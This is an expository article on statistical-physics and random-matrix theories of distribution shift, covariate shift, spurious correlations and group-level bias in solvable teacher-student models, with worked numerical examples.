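# Distribution shift, spurious correlations and bias in exactly solvable learning models

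## Solvable learning models and the kinds of shift they can represent

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it is later used on. A classifier that is accurate on its training data can do badly on the later data. Its accuracy can also differ between groups of people or objects within a single dataset. In most research on these failures, researchers train networks on real or edited datasets and measure what happens. A smaller literature studies solvable models, which are learning problems simple enough that theorists can compute the typical error from a few equations instead of by simulation. These models are useful because each property of the data is a separate number that theorists can change while holding the others fixed, whereas in a collection of photographs the lighting, subjects and backgrounds all vary together.

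Theorists have used exactly solvable learning models to study errors on new kinds of input, unequal accuracy across groups, and reliance on features that predict the label only in training. It is harder to say whether these models also describe goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays capable in new situations but pursues an unintended goal. The answer depends on what the models contain.

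### Teacher and student

Nearly all solvable learning models share one design. The inputs are lists of d random numbers, usually drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. A fixed rule, the teacher, labels each input. A training algorithm then fits a second model, the student, to n labelled examples without access to the teacher's weights. Because the theorist chose the teacher, every possible input has a correct label, and the generalization error can be defined exactly. For a classifier, it is the probability that the student and teacher disagree on a new input.

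The simplest case is the perceptron, a classifier that draws one flat boundary through the input space. The teacher is a vector w\* of d weights that labels an input x with the sign of w\*·x/√d, and the student is another vector w that predicts the sign of w·x/√d. Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, calculated how well such a student performs when trained with the standard losses. Other theorists enlarge both networks. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, gave the student more hidden units than its teacher. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026) uses a convolutional teacher, a type of network common in image recognition.

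### Why a few numbers determine the error

A student may have thousands of weights. Yet to know whether it agrees with the teacher on an input x, one needs only two numbers, u = w\*·x/√d and v = w·x/√d, and then only their signs. For Gaussian inputs u and v are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, so their two variances and their covariance describe them completely. If the inputs are also isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction, these three quantities are

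- the squared norm of the teacher, |w\*|²/d, which theorists commonly set to 1;
- the squared norm of the student, Q = |w|²/d;
- the overlap of student and teacher, R = w·w\*/d.

Physicists call R and Q order parameters, a term from the study of matter, where a few bulk quantities summarise a huge number of particles. Loureiro's tutorial slides *A Statistical Physics Perspective On the theory of Machine Learning* (2026) give the example of a model magnet whose energy depends on its many atomic spins only through their average.

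The error follows from a short geometric argument. Project the input onto the plane that contains w and w\*. Isotropic inputs point in every direction of this plane with equal probability. The two decision boundaries are lines through the origin, and they cross at the same angle θ as the two weight vectors. Student and teacher disagree exactly when the input falls into one of the two wedges between the lines. Each wedge takes up θ out of 2π, so the disagreement has probability 2θ/2π = θ/π. Since cos θ = R/√Q for a teacher of unit norm,

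error = arccos(R/√Q)/π.

If R/√Q = 0.9, the angle is 0.451 radians, or about 26 degrees, and the error is 0.451/3.142, about 14.4%. A student with no overlap is wrong half the time. The error changes steeply near perfect alignment. It is still 4.5% at an alignment of 0.99, and an error of 1% requires an alignment of about 0.9995. Doubling all the student's weights doesn't change the error, because R and √Q both double. *Generalization properties of the token perceptron* (2026) derives a version of this formula for students whose outputs are vectors, and recovers the classical expression when the output has a single component.

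The formula holds in any dimension, as Aubin and colleagues point out, but high dimension makes R and Q predictable. Two students trained on different random datasets of the same size end up with different weights, and in low dimension their overlaps with the teacher also differ. But R and Q are averages over d coordinates, so their fluctuations vanish as d grows, and practically every dataset of a given size leads to the same R and Q, and hence to the same error. High dimension also loosens the assumption that the inputs are Gaussian. In *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, Mignacco and Mori (2025) note that their results also hold for non-Gaussian inputs of finite variance, because a sum of many random terms is close to Gaussian.

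Theorists send the number of samples n and the dimension d to infinity together, keeping the ratio α = n/d constant. This is called the proportional limit. If d went to infinity with n fixed, the student would learn next to nothing about the teacher; if n went to infinity with d fixed, a linear student would recover a linear teacher and no interesting error would remain. Aubin and colleagues found that their predictions in this limit closely matched the results for students of dimension 1,000. Their exact calculation also showed that, with well-chosen regularization (a penalty on large weights), the error of logistic regression falls in proportion to 1/α when α is large, whereas the general-purpose bounds of learning theory guarantee only 1/√α. At that rate, a hundred times more data reduces the error by a factor of 100, while the bounds guarantee only a factor of 10.

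Richer data need more order parameters, but still only a few. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) studied inputs that form m clusters, each with its own teacher. They tracked 2m + 1 order parameters: the student's overlap with each teacher, its overlap with each cluster centre, and its norm.

### Two ways to solve a model

The remaining step is to find the values of the order parameters. Physicists mainly use one technique to find them at the end of training and another to track them during training.

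The replica method, which comes from the theory of spin glasses (disordered magnets), describes the student at the end of training on a fixed dataset. It treats the training loss as an energy and assigns every possible student w a probability proportional to exp(−β × loss). As β increases, the distribution concentrates on the student with the lowest loss. The typical properties of that student follow from the logarithm of the normalizing constant Z, averaged over random training sets. This average is difficult to calculate directly, but the average of Z^k is easier when k is a whole number, because Z^k describes k copies of the student ("replicas") that share one training set. The two are linked by the identity log Z = lim (Z^k − 1)/k as k goes to 0. The theorist therefore calculates the average of Z^k for whole k, expresses it in terms of the overlaps of the copies with each other and with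 the teacher, extends the expression to k = 0, and keeps the overlaps that dominate as d grows. This gives a small set of equations for R, Q and some auxiliary quantities, which a computer solves by repeated substitution.

Mathematicians do not accept a replica calculation as a proof because the step from whole numbers to zero lacks a general justification, but the method has a good record. Aubin and colleagues used an inequality from probability theory to prove the replica equations for perceptrons with a convex loss (one without misleading local minima) and a penalty on the squared weights. Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022), in *Bias-inducing geometries*, call the method "non-rigorous yet exact". They used it for their teacher-mixture model, in which each group is a Gaussian cloud of inputs with its own teacher, and left the proof for later. The missing proof is a weak reason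 to doubt their numbers, because their loss is convex, others have found proofs in similar settings, and their simulations match the theory.

The other technique follows the student through training by online stochastic gradient descent, where each update of the weights uses one fresh example and then discards it. A single update moves the order parameters by an amount of order 1/d, partly at random. Over d updates, the random parts largely cancel and the average motion remains. If one unit of time stands for d examples, the order parameters follow ordinary differential equations, and they determine the error at any moment. Biehl, Schwarze, Saad, Solla and Riegler derived such equations heuristically for two-layer networks. Goldt and colleagues later proved that, over a fixed stretch of training time, the expected gap between the equations and actual training is at most a constant divided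 by the square root of the input dimension. Jain and colleagues proved a similar result for a linear student with clustered data, where the equations are simple enough to solve in closed form.

Replica results describe a student after training but not how it learned, which can matter. In two-layer networks, Goldt and colleagues show that the error stays on a long plateau while every hidden unit of the student resembles every unit of the teacher about equally, then drops sharply once the units specialize. The online equations capture this, but an online student never sees an example twice and so cannot memorize its training set. The equations therefore cannot describe effects that arise from fitting a limited dataset too closely.

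### Four kinds of shift

Covariate shift changes the distribution of the inputs, p(x), but not the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns from pictures taken by day and then has to work at night. Brightness and contrast change, but the correct label for a pedestrian does not. Solvable models represent this shift by changing the covariance matrix of the inputs, which describes how strongly they vary in each direction. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, use one covariance for training and another for testing and keep the teacher fixed. For the perceptron, the angle formula still holds if one weights each overlap by the test covariance. A difference between student and teacher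 in some direction then adds more to the test error when the test inputs vary more in that direction.

In the reverse case, often called concept shift, p(x) stays fixed and the labelling rule p(y|x) changes. If a health authority lowers the blood-pressure threshold for diagnosing hypertension, some patients receive a different diagnosis for the same reading. A solvable model represents this with a second teacher, whose overlap with the first measures how far the rule has moved. If a student that matches the first teacher perfectly is tested on isotropic inputs against a second teacher with an overlap of 0.9, the formula above gives an increase in error from zero to 14.4%. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues vary this overlap directly. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, obtain the second teacher by adding a random vector to the first. In both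 models the two rules apply to different groups at the same time, so a single student has to compromise between them.

Group proportions can also change while everything within each group stays the same. For example, a company might train a speech recognizer mostly on adult voices and sell it to primary schools. In the solvable model, this shift changes the probability that an input comes from each Gaussian cloud. Once the student is trained, its overall error is the average of the group errors weighted by group size. With errors of 5% on adults and 20% on children, a test set of nine adults to one child gives 6.5%, and an even split gives 12.5%. Changing the proportions in the training data matters more, because it changes what the student learns.

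The last kind of shift involves spurious features, which correlate with the label in training without determining it. Photographs of cows tend to show grass and those of camels sand, so a classifier can score well by using the ground, but then misclassify a cow on a beach. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, build the input from two blocks, a core feature that determines the label, such as a boat, and a spurious one, such as the blue water behind it. The correlation is in the part of the covariance matrix that links the blocks. They test the student on inputs that pair the old background with an independently drawn core feature, such as a truck in front of blue water, which sets that part to zero. Jain and colleagues represent the correlation geometrically. Their two clouds share one teacher, and the shift vector, the direction between the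 clouds' centres, overlaps slightly with the teacher. Positive labels are therefore more common in one cloud than in the other, and a student can guess many labels from the cloud alone.

These four kinds overlap. In Bombari and Mondelli's model, the label always depends on the core feature, so breaking the spurious correlation changes p(x) but not p(y|x), which is by definition a covariate shift. A change in group proportions is also a covariate shift if all groups follow the same rule, but generally not if their rules differ and the input does not reveal the group. Taxonomies therefore classify spurious correlation differently. *Change is Hard* (2023) lists it as one type of subpopulation shift, while *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) makes it a main category. It is better to compare theoretical results by which part of the model was changed than by the name of the shift.

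### Who does this research

Two communities calculate these quantities. The older one works in the statistical physics of learning and is now based largely in Europe. Loureiro, at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, traces the field from John Hopfield's 1982 model of memory to Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida's work on the perceptron later that decade. The teacher-mixture model belongs to this tradition. Sarao Mannelli, who is also an author of *Bias in Motion*, and colleagues worked in London, Trieste and Milan, apart from one co-author at Google Research in Montreal. The other community works in random matrix theory and high-dimensional statistics. It includes Tripuraneni and colleagues at Berkeley and Google, Subramonian and colleagues at UCLA, Meta, Concordia and Mila, and Bombari and Mondelli at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria.

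The two communities are therefore easier to tell apart by method than by geography. The second mostly studies ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights. Its solution has an explicit formula, so the error can be written in terms of properties of large random matrices that settle to fixed values in the proportional limit, and the results usually come with proofs. This error is a squared distance between predicted and true values, whereas the teacher-mixture results on fairness concern the share of correct classifications, so figures from the two sides are not directly comparable. The methods also overlap. Aubin and colleagues include physicists who proved a replica result with a statistician's tool, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2021) applies the replica method to a regression problem of the kind that random-matrix theorists study.

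## Covariate shift: new inputs, same rule

Linear regression shows how a change of inputs can raise the error even though the labelling rule stays the same. The teacher is a vector β that assigns each input x the value β·x, and the student is an estimate β̂ fitted to noisy measurements of those values. On a new input, the student misses the true value by (β̂ − β)·x. The test error is the average of the square of this difference over the test inputs. If the inputs have mean zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated, the cross terms average to zero, which leaves

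test error = sum over directions i of (β̂ᵢ − βᵢ)² × (variance of the test inputs in direction i).

The training distribution does not appear in this sum. It affects the error only through β̂.

Suppose a student has estimation errors of 0.1 and 0.5 in two directions, and the training inputs have variances of 1 and 0.01 in those directions. On new inputs from the same distribution, its error is 0.1² × 1 + 0.5² × 0.01 = 0.0125. The larger mistake adds little because the inputs hardly vary in that direction. If the two variances are swapped in the test inputs, the error is 0.1² × 0.01 + 0.5² × 1 = 0.2501, about twenty times as large, although the teacher and student are unchanged. A model of house prices could fail like this if its training data came from a town where every house is about equally far from the railway. Its estimate of the effect of distance may be badly wrong, but the mistake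 only becomes visible when someone uses the model in the countryside, where distances vary more.

The example is typical, because a student learns least about the directions in which its training inputs vary least. Tripuraneni and colleagues give the exact expected error for ordinary least squares with m examples in d dimensions and label noise of variance σ²:

expected test error = σ²/(m − d − 1) × sum over i of rᵢ/λᵢ,

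where λᵢ is the variance of the training inputs in direction i and rᵢ that of the test inputs. Without a shift, every ratio is 1 and the sum is d. For two directions with variances of 1 and 0.01, swapping the variances raises the sum from 2 to 100.01, so the expected error grows fiftyfold. More data lowers the error before and after the shift by the same factor, so the ratio stays at fifty. A shift can also help. If the test inputs have all their variance, 1.01, in the direction that the student learned well, the sum is 1.01 and the error falls by about half.

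### Kernel regression and the overlap matrix

A linear student can only learn linear rules. Kernel regression can also learn nonlinear ones, and most of the same mathematics applies. A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. The student's prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the P training examples, and training chooses the weights that minimize the squared error plus a penalty λ on complicated functions. A very wide neural network, suitably initialized and trained by gradient descent, makes the same predictions as kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel.

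Abdulkadir Canatar, Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan of Harvard used the replica method to calculate the error of kernel regression under covariate shift in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*. Their calculation starts from the eigenfunctions φ₁, φ₂, … of the kernel, which replace the separate directions of linear regression. On the training inputs, these functions are uncorrelated and have a mean square of 1. Each has an eigenvalue ηᵢ, its weight in the kernel. The teacher is a sum of eigenfunctions with coefficients aᵢ. Averaged over training sets, the student recovers a fraction Pηᵢ/(Pηᵢ + κ) of each coefficient, where κ is the solution of

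κ = λ + κ × sum over i of ηᵢ/(Pηᵢ + κ).

After training on P examples, the part of component i that the student has not learned is vᵢ = κaᵢ/(Pηᵢ + κ). The student has therefore learned 90% of the component if Pηᵢ is 9κ, and 10% if Pηᵢ is κ/9. According to the summary of the replica theory in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), P examples without a penalty are enough to learn roughly the P components with the largest eigenvalues.

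So far the test distribution has played no role. It enters through the overlap matrix O, whose entry Oᵢⱼ is the average of φᵢ(x)φⱼ(x) over the test inputs. If ε² is the variance of the label noise, the error is

error = vᵀOv + γ′/(1 − γ) × (ε² + vᵀv).

Here γ′ is P times the sum of Oᵢᵢηᵢ²/(Pηᵢ + κ)², and γ is the same quantity with every Oᵢᵢ set to 1. The term vᵀOv is the bias, the error of the average student. The rest is the variance, which arises because students trained on different samples make different predictions. If the training and test distributions match, O is the identity matrix.

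The bias term has the same form as the sum for linear regression. For linear students whose training and test inputs vary along the same directions, O is diagonal, and each entry is the test variance divided by the training variance. In the example with swapped variances, the entries are 0.01 and 100. Because the eigenfunctions have unit mean square on the training inputs, each estimation error is multiplied by the training standard deviation, so 0.1 and 0.5 become 0.1 × √1 = 0.1 and 0.5 × √0.01 = 0.05. Then vᵀOv = 0.1² × 0.01 + 0.05² × 100 = 0.2501, as before.

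Since the eigenfunctions depend on the kernel, the same shift can be mild for one kernel and severe for another. *Kernel Methods for Learning Operators with Multiple Inputs and Outputs* (2026) reports such a difference for a diffusion–reaction equation. On three shifted test sets, a student with the common radial-basis-function kernel had errors of 56.22%, 83.90% and 0.33%, while a student with a different kernel had errors of 3.53%, 4.05% and 0.12%. In a related experiment on the same equation, radial-basis-function kernels had the lowest error on unshifted data, 0.75%. A low error on the training distribution is therefore a poor guide to choosing a kernel when the inputs will change.

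### When a mismatch lowers the error

With noise-free labels, a shift changes the error by vᵀO′v, where O′ is O minus (1 − γ′)/(1 − γ) times the identity. O′ can have negative eigenvalues, and if v lies mostly along their eigenvectors, the student is more accurate on the shifted inputs than on the training distribution.

Canatar and colleagues searched for helpful and harmful test distributions over 1,000 images of handwritten eights and nines from the MNIST collection. They kept the training distribution uniform and adjusted each image's probability of appearing in the test. Because their error formula is differentiable, they could use gradient descent to find a helpful distribution and gradient ascent to find a harmful one. Images that were common in one were rare in the other. The improvement is weak, however, because the helpful distribution concentrates on the single image with the smallest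 error as the search continues.

The same formula can also be used to choose the training distribution for a fixed test distribution, which is more useful. The procedure assigns a probability to every image in the pool, recomputes the eigenfunctions and the overlap matrix for those probabilities, solves for κ, evaluates the predicted error, and adjusts the probabilities to lower it. For a budget of 30 examples and a uniform test distribution, the optimized probabilities were highest for images close to the centre of their class, and students trained on samples from this distribution had a lower error than students trained on uniform samples. In general, the procedure concentrated nearly all the probability on about as many images as the budget allowed. When the training sample was larger than the budget used in the optimization, the error stopped falling, and uniform sampling could give a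 lower error.

A linear example explains why a narrower training distribution can help. Let the test inputs vary equally in all directions and the training inputs vary equally in M of them and not at all in the others. Without label noise or penalty, and for P no larger than M, the formula reduces to

error = test variance × [(1 − P/M) × S + (1 − S)],

where S is the share of the teacher's squared weights that lies in the M directions. In one of the authors' simulations, the inputs had 120 dimensions and the teacher had 40 large weights, 20 weights about a tenth as large, and 60 weights of zero. The 40 large weights therefore held about 99.5% of the total. With 40 training examples, the formula gives an error of 67% of the test variance if the training inputs cover all 120 directions, 33% if they cover the 60 that matter, and 0.5% if they cover only the 40 with large weights. At 60 examples,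 the choice of 60 directions wins, because its error reaches zero and the other stays at 0.5% for ever. No amount of data corrects a mistake in a direction that the training inputs never explore, unless the test inputs do not vary in it either.

Label noise is another reason to use fewer training directions. Without a penalty, the error of a linear student peaks when there are about as many examples as directions, because the student then fits the noise exactly. This is one form of double descent, in which the error falls, rises to a peak and falls again. Using fewer training directions moves the peak to a smaller sample size.

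In all of these digit experiments, the predicted errors agreed closely with those of kernel regression and of three-layer networks with 2,000 units per layer. This agreement supports the unproven replica formula, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary deep learning. The networks used an initialization that makes wide networks behave like kernel regression, so their errors were unlikely to differ much from the predictions.

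### Which shifts are harder

Tripuraneni and colleagues proved their theory by assuming more about the data. Their inputs are Gaussian, and their teacher is a linear rule with random weights plus label noise. The student is a network with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights. Training fits only the output weights, by ridge regression on the outputs of the hidden units, which are called random features. In the proportional limit, where the number of features N, the input dimension and the number of examples m grow in proportion, such a student can learn only the linear part of any rule, so assuming a linear teacher is less restrictive than it seems.

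It's hard to tell from the many entries of the overlap matrix whether a shift will do harm, so Tripuraneni and colleagues looked for a simple criterion. They call one shift easier than another if its total test variance is no larger and the ratio of its test variance to the other's never decreases from directions of low training variance to directions of high training variance. The most useful comparison is with no shift at all. A shift is hard if the test inputs vary relatively less in the directions of high training variance and relatively more in the directions of low training variance. The swapped variances are an example, with a ratio of test to training variance of 0.01 in the strong direction and 100 in the weak one. An easy shift does the opposite and lowers the error.

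If the total variance is the same in all cases, as it is after the usual standardization of data, a harder shift never has a lower bias than an easier one. Its total error is never lower either, as long as the label noise stays below a threshold that depends on the activation function. For ReLU, the threshold is 1 − 2/π, or about 36%, of the variance of the noise-free labels. With more noise, an easy shift can produce a larger error than a hard one, because the student has fitted noise in the directions that the test emphasizes. A well-chosen penalty restores the expected order. The proof covers infinitely many features, and numerical calculations show the same behavior for finite numbers.

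Many pairs of shifts cannot be ranked in this way. For example, a shift that moves variance from both the strongest and the weakest directions to those in between is neither easy nor hard. The authors constructed two shifts of the same four variances where which one gives the larger error depends on the number of features and the activation function. For shifts that are neither easy nor hard, they bound the error above and below by multiples of the unshifted error, and these bounds tighten as the ratio of test to training variance becomes more uniform across directions.

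### Model size and the error before and after a shift

Practitioners have noticed that large networks often lose less accuracy under distribution shift than small ones. The random-feature model reproduces this. Without a penalty, and with more features than examples, the formulas of Tripuraneni and colleagues can be put in the form

error = A + B × m/(N − m),

where A and B depend on the data and the test distribution but not on N. The factor m/(N − m) is 10 when there are 10% more features than examples, 1 when there are twice as many, and 0.1 when there are eleven times as many. Adding features therefore lowers the error on any test distribution. For a hard shift with unchanged total variance, B is at least as large as it is without the shift, so the gap between the two errors also narrows as the network grows. It generally does not close, because the two values of A differ as well.

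The same expression explains an observation from image recognition. Recht and others had found that when one classifier was a percentage point more accurate than another on the CIFAR-10 test images, it tended to be about 1.7 points more accurate on a newly collected set, CIFAR-10.1. Across many models, the two accuracies lay close to a straight line. In the random-feature model, write A and B for the unshifted test and A′ and B′ for the shifted one. Both errors contain the same factor m/(N − m), and eliminating it gives

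shifted error = A′ − (B′/B) × A + (B′/B) × unshifted error.

As the number of features varies, the two errors move along a straight line with slope B′/B, which is at least 1 for a hard shift and at most 1 for an easy one. Tripuraneni and colleagues compared this prediction with published accuracies on two variants of the ImageNet photographs. The slope was above 1 for greyscale images and below 1 for images whose labels human annotators largely agreed on. The match is encouraging but only qualitative, because the theory describes the squared error of one kind of model at different sizes, whereas the published figures are classification accuracies of many different networks. The predicted relation is also far from straight when there are fewer features than examples.

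The benefit of a larger model also depends on the scale of the test inputs. If they are larger or smaller overall than the training inputs, a nonlinear activation responds to them differently, and the student can systematically overestimate the teacher's weights. In one example, where the test inputs had a quarter of the training variance, the error of an over-parameterized student rose with the number of features. Choosing the best penalty for each model size removed this increase.

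When the student has infinitely many features and the shift leaves the total variance of the inputs unchanged, the best penalty is the same for every shift, so one can tune it on held-out training data without any data from the test distribution. Canatar and colleagues found something similar in their linear example, where the best penalty depends on the label noise and the number of training directions but not on the variance of the test inputs. But when the student has fewer features than examples and the shift is hard, the best penalty for the test distribution can be much larger than the one that looks best on training data.

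### Limits, and work that loosens them

Both theories require the test distribution as an input, but in many applications it isn't known in advance. Canatar and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation of their method for choosing training data. The method in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) requires only a sample of unlabelled test inputs in addition to the labelled training data. It uses half of the data to estimate both the labelling rule and the density ratio, which is how much more common each input is in the test than in training. For very smooth functions, the convergence rates in *Into the danger zone* (2026) depend only on the region that contains the test inputs, not on how the inputs are distributed within it, though the estimator still needs a rough estimate of that region. Both papers give bounds or rates rather than the exact error.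 These results hold more widely but do not predict how a typical student will perform.

The formulas are also limited to averages. Canatar and colleagues average over training sets, Tripuraneni and colleagues also average over random teachers, and both then average over test inputs. A low average can hide large differences in error between groups, and both papers name worst-case error over several test distributions as an open problem. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives a guarantee instead. Its kernel-based algorithm fits the training data, then checks on the test inputs whether the features it used are still adequate. Its error exceeds the benchmark by at most a set tolerance, except with a small probability of failure chosen beforehand. This protects against unexpected test distributions, but the guarantee covers only the average error within each one, so the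 error can still be much higher for some groups.

The formulas also describe students only at the end of training. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) removes this restriction for linear models trained by stochastic gradient descent, and gives the term through which a different test covariance affects the error during training. The shift does not change the training dynamics, because the student is not trained on the test inputs.

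The most serious limit is that the kernel or the features stay fixed. Networks in practical use change their features as they learn, which also changes the directions in which they are accurate, so an overlap matrix computed for the initial kernel may be a poor guide to the trained network. Theorists have begun to calculate what happens after a single training step on the first layer. *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* (2025) does so for inputs that form Gaussian clusters, and *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives the limiting bias and variance for networks without nonlinear activations. These results describe the trained student, but a theory of covariate shift also has to average that student's error over a second input distribution, which is harder than with fixed features because the features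 now depend on the training data. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026) suggests that a shift could even help two-layer networks skip the early phases of training.

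## Unequal accuracy across groups in the teacher-mixture model

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues put groups into the model so that they could calculate how accuracy differs between them, which an average test error does not show. Their motivating example is drug testing. Trials have often included few women, sometimes on the grounds that fluctuating hormone levels make their data more variable. Women then suffered more side effects. In the teacher-mixture model, men and women would form two overlapping clouds of patients, and each patient's label would record whether the drug works for them.

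### Two clouds, two teachers, one student

Every example belongs to group + or group −, written c = +1 or c = −1. Its input is

x = c × v/√d + √Δ_c × z,

where v is the shift vector, z is a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and Δ_c is the variance of the group. The entries of v are random with variance 1, so v has a length of about √d, and the two centres, v/√d and −v/√d, lie about 1 from the origin in any dimension. The inputs scatter much more widely, at a distance of about √(Δ_c × d) from their centre. Most of this scatter is at right angles to v, but the clouds also overlap along v. With groups of equal size and a variance of 0.5, an observer who knew v exactly would still assign about 8% of the inputs to the wrong group.

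Each group has its own teacher, a vector T_c of squared length d, and the correct label is the sign of T_c·x/√d + b_c. The theorist can set these quantities:

- the group share ρ, the fraction of examples that come from group +;
- the variances Δ₊ and Δ₋, which set the width of each cloud;
- the label thresholds b₊ and b₋, where a higher value gives more members of the group a positive label;
- the alignments m₊ = T₊·v/d and m₋ = T₋·v/d of the teachers with the shift vector;
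- the similarity q_T = T₊·T₋/d of the two teachers, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated;
- the number of examples per dimension, α = n/d.

The alignments create a correlation between group and label. The share of positive labels is Φ((b₊ + m₊)/√Δ₊) in group + and Φ((b₋ − m₋)/√Δ₋) in group −, where Φ(s) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below s. With both alignments at 0.2, both variances at 0.5 and both thresholds at zero, the shares are 61% and 39%.

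The student has one weight vector w and one threshold b, and predicts the sign of w·x/√d + b. It has no access to group labels. The calculation covers any convex loss, but the published results use logistic regression with a penalty of λ|w|²/2.

### From training to eleven unknowns

In the replica calculation, the typical trained student has the statistics of a simple mixture:

w = (m̂v + R̂₊T₊ + R̂₋T₋ + √Q̂ × ξ)/(λ + δq̂).

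Here ξ is a vector of independent Gaussian noise, and the letters with hats are single numbers. Training can therefore put four things into the student: the majority's rule, the minority's rule, the direction that separates the groups, and noise from the limited sample. The order parameters follow by taking products with this expression. For example, the student's overlap with the first teacher is

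R₊ = w·T₊/d = (m̂m₊ + R̂₊ + q_T × R̂₋)/(λ + δq̂).

The last term in the brackets describes how learning from one group helps with the other. What the student learns from group − also raises its overlap with the teacher of group +, in proportion to the similarity of the two teachers. The overlap R₋ with the teacher of group −, the overlap m with the shift vector and the squared norm Q have similar formulas.

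A second set of equations gives the numbers with hats. Each is proportional to α and to a derivative of a single function, which contains the loss, the group shares and the variances. Evaluating this function means averaging over groups, labels and one Gaussian variable. Each combination of these three requires a one-dimensional optimization that balances the loss on a single example against a penalty for moving the student's output on it. Counting the student's threshold b and an auxiliary variance δq, there are eleven unknowns in total, however many weights the student has.

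The accuracy on group c is then the probability that the group's teacher and the student give outputs with the same sign. Before the sign is taken, the teacher's output is Gaussian with mean c × m_c + b_c and variance Δ_c. The student's output has mean c × m + b and variance Δ_c × Q, and the covariance of the two outputs is Δ_c × R_c. If both means are zero, the error is arccos(R_c/√Q)/π, which is the angle formula for the perceptron.

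### Disparate impact in a worked case

Suppose group + is the minority, both clouds are centred at the origin, the thresholds are zero, and q_T = 0.8. A student that copies the majority's teacher makes no mistakes on the majority. The angle between the two teachers is arccos(0.8), or about 0.644 radians, so this student misclassifies 0.644/π, or about 20.5%, of the minority's inputs.

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues measure bias by the disparate impact, which they define as the accuracy on group + divided by the accuracy on group −. They treat a value below 0.8 as a sign of serious bias. The student's value here is 0.795/1, or 0.795, just below that threshold. The disparate impact equals 0.8 when the similarity is cos(36°), or 0.809.

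Training produces a student close to the majority's teacher. Turning the student from that teacher towards the minority's adds as much to the majority's error as it takes from the minority's. So when 90% of the inputs come from the majority, the overall error is lowest for an exact copy of the majority's teacher, at about 2%, compared with 10.2% for a student halfway between the two. Logistic regression minimizes a smoother loss and compromises a little. With unlimited data and equal variances, its weights point in the direction 0.9 × T₋ + 0.1 × T₊, which gives errors of 1.9% for the majority and 18.5% for the minority, and a disparate impact of 0.83. More data from the same population would not help the minority, because the student has already reached its best fit.

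The gap can be larger when data is limited. In calculations by Sarao Mannelli and colleagues with half as many examples as dimensions and alignments of 0.2, the disparate impact fell below 0.8 when the minority was small and the two rules were dissimilar.

The threshold of 0.8 comes from American employment law, where it applies to selection rates rather than accuracies. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection procedure generally counts as having an adverse impact if one race, sex or ethnic group is selected at less than four-fifths of the rate of the group with the highest rate. This rule compares how often people receive the favourable outcome, whether or not the decision is correct. The ratio of selection rates and the ratio of accuracies can therefore fall on opposite sides of 0.8. In the worked case, the student gives a positive label to half of each group, so the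 selection rates are equal although the accuracy ratio is 0.795. In the earlier example, where 61% of one group and 39% of the other have positive labels, a perfect classifier has an accuracy ratio of 1 but a ratio of selection rates of only 0.64. Results about disparate impact in the model therefore concern accuracy, and are of little use for judging compliance with the law.

The legal rule may also be withdrawn. According to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), in October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sent the White House for review a final rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of these guidelines, probably including those on adverse impact. The commission planned final action for November. Employers could still face claims under the Civil Rights Act itself.

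### Bias when one rule fits both groups

When the two groups have different teachers, some unfairness is unavoidable for a single linear student. But the calculation also shows large accuracy gaps between the groups when q_T = 1, where both have the same teacher and a student could in principle label everyone correctly.

The cause is easiest to see with equal variances and no label thresholds. Replacing x by −x then turns one group's cloud into the other's and reverses every label, so a student with a threshold of zero would be equally accurate on both. The whole gap therefore comes from the student's learned threshold. With an alignment of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5, 76% of group + but only 24% of group − have positive labels. If group − is the majority, most labels in the training set are negative. A student with little data estimates the teacher's direction only roughly, and can easily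 improve its fit on the majority with a negative threshold. In the extreme case it always predicts a negative label, which is correct for 76% of the majority and 24% of the minority, a disparate impact of 0.32.

This bias disappears if the shared teacher is at right angles to the shift vector, because the labels are then evenly split in both groups and a threshold offers no benefit. More data also reduces it, because a misleading threshold no longer improves the predictions of a student that has learned the teacher's direction well. In the calculations, the range of group shares and alignments with a disparate impact below 0.8 shrank as α increased. A larger dataset with the same group shares can therefore correct errors caused by scarce data, but not errors caused by groups having different rules, because a single boundary can't match both rules.

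Accuracy can also differ between groups of equal size. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues fixed the alignment at 0.5 and the number of examples at half the dimension, again with a shared teacher, and varied the two variances. When the groups were the same size, the student was less accurate on the group with the larger variance. When one group was a minority of only 10%, the student could still be more accurate on it if its inputs were concentrated enough. A group with a smaller variance is probably easier to classify because more of it lies on one side of the teacher's boundary. By the formula for the label shares, 94% of group + lies on the positive side at a variance of 0.1, compared with 76% at a variance of 0.5. If the alignment were zero, the variance would make no difference here, because the angle formula does not contain it.

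For the drug trials, this result reverses the old argument for leaving women out. If women's responses vary more, a trial needs more women than men to reach the same accuracy for both. The result also weakens the case for resampling, a common remedy that equalizes the number of examples from each group regardless of how hard each group is to learn.

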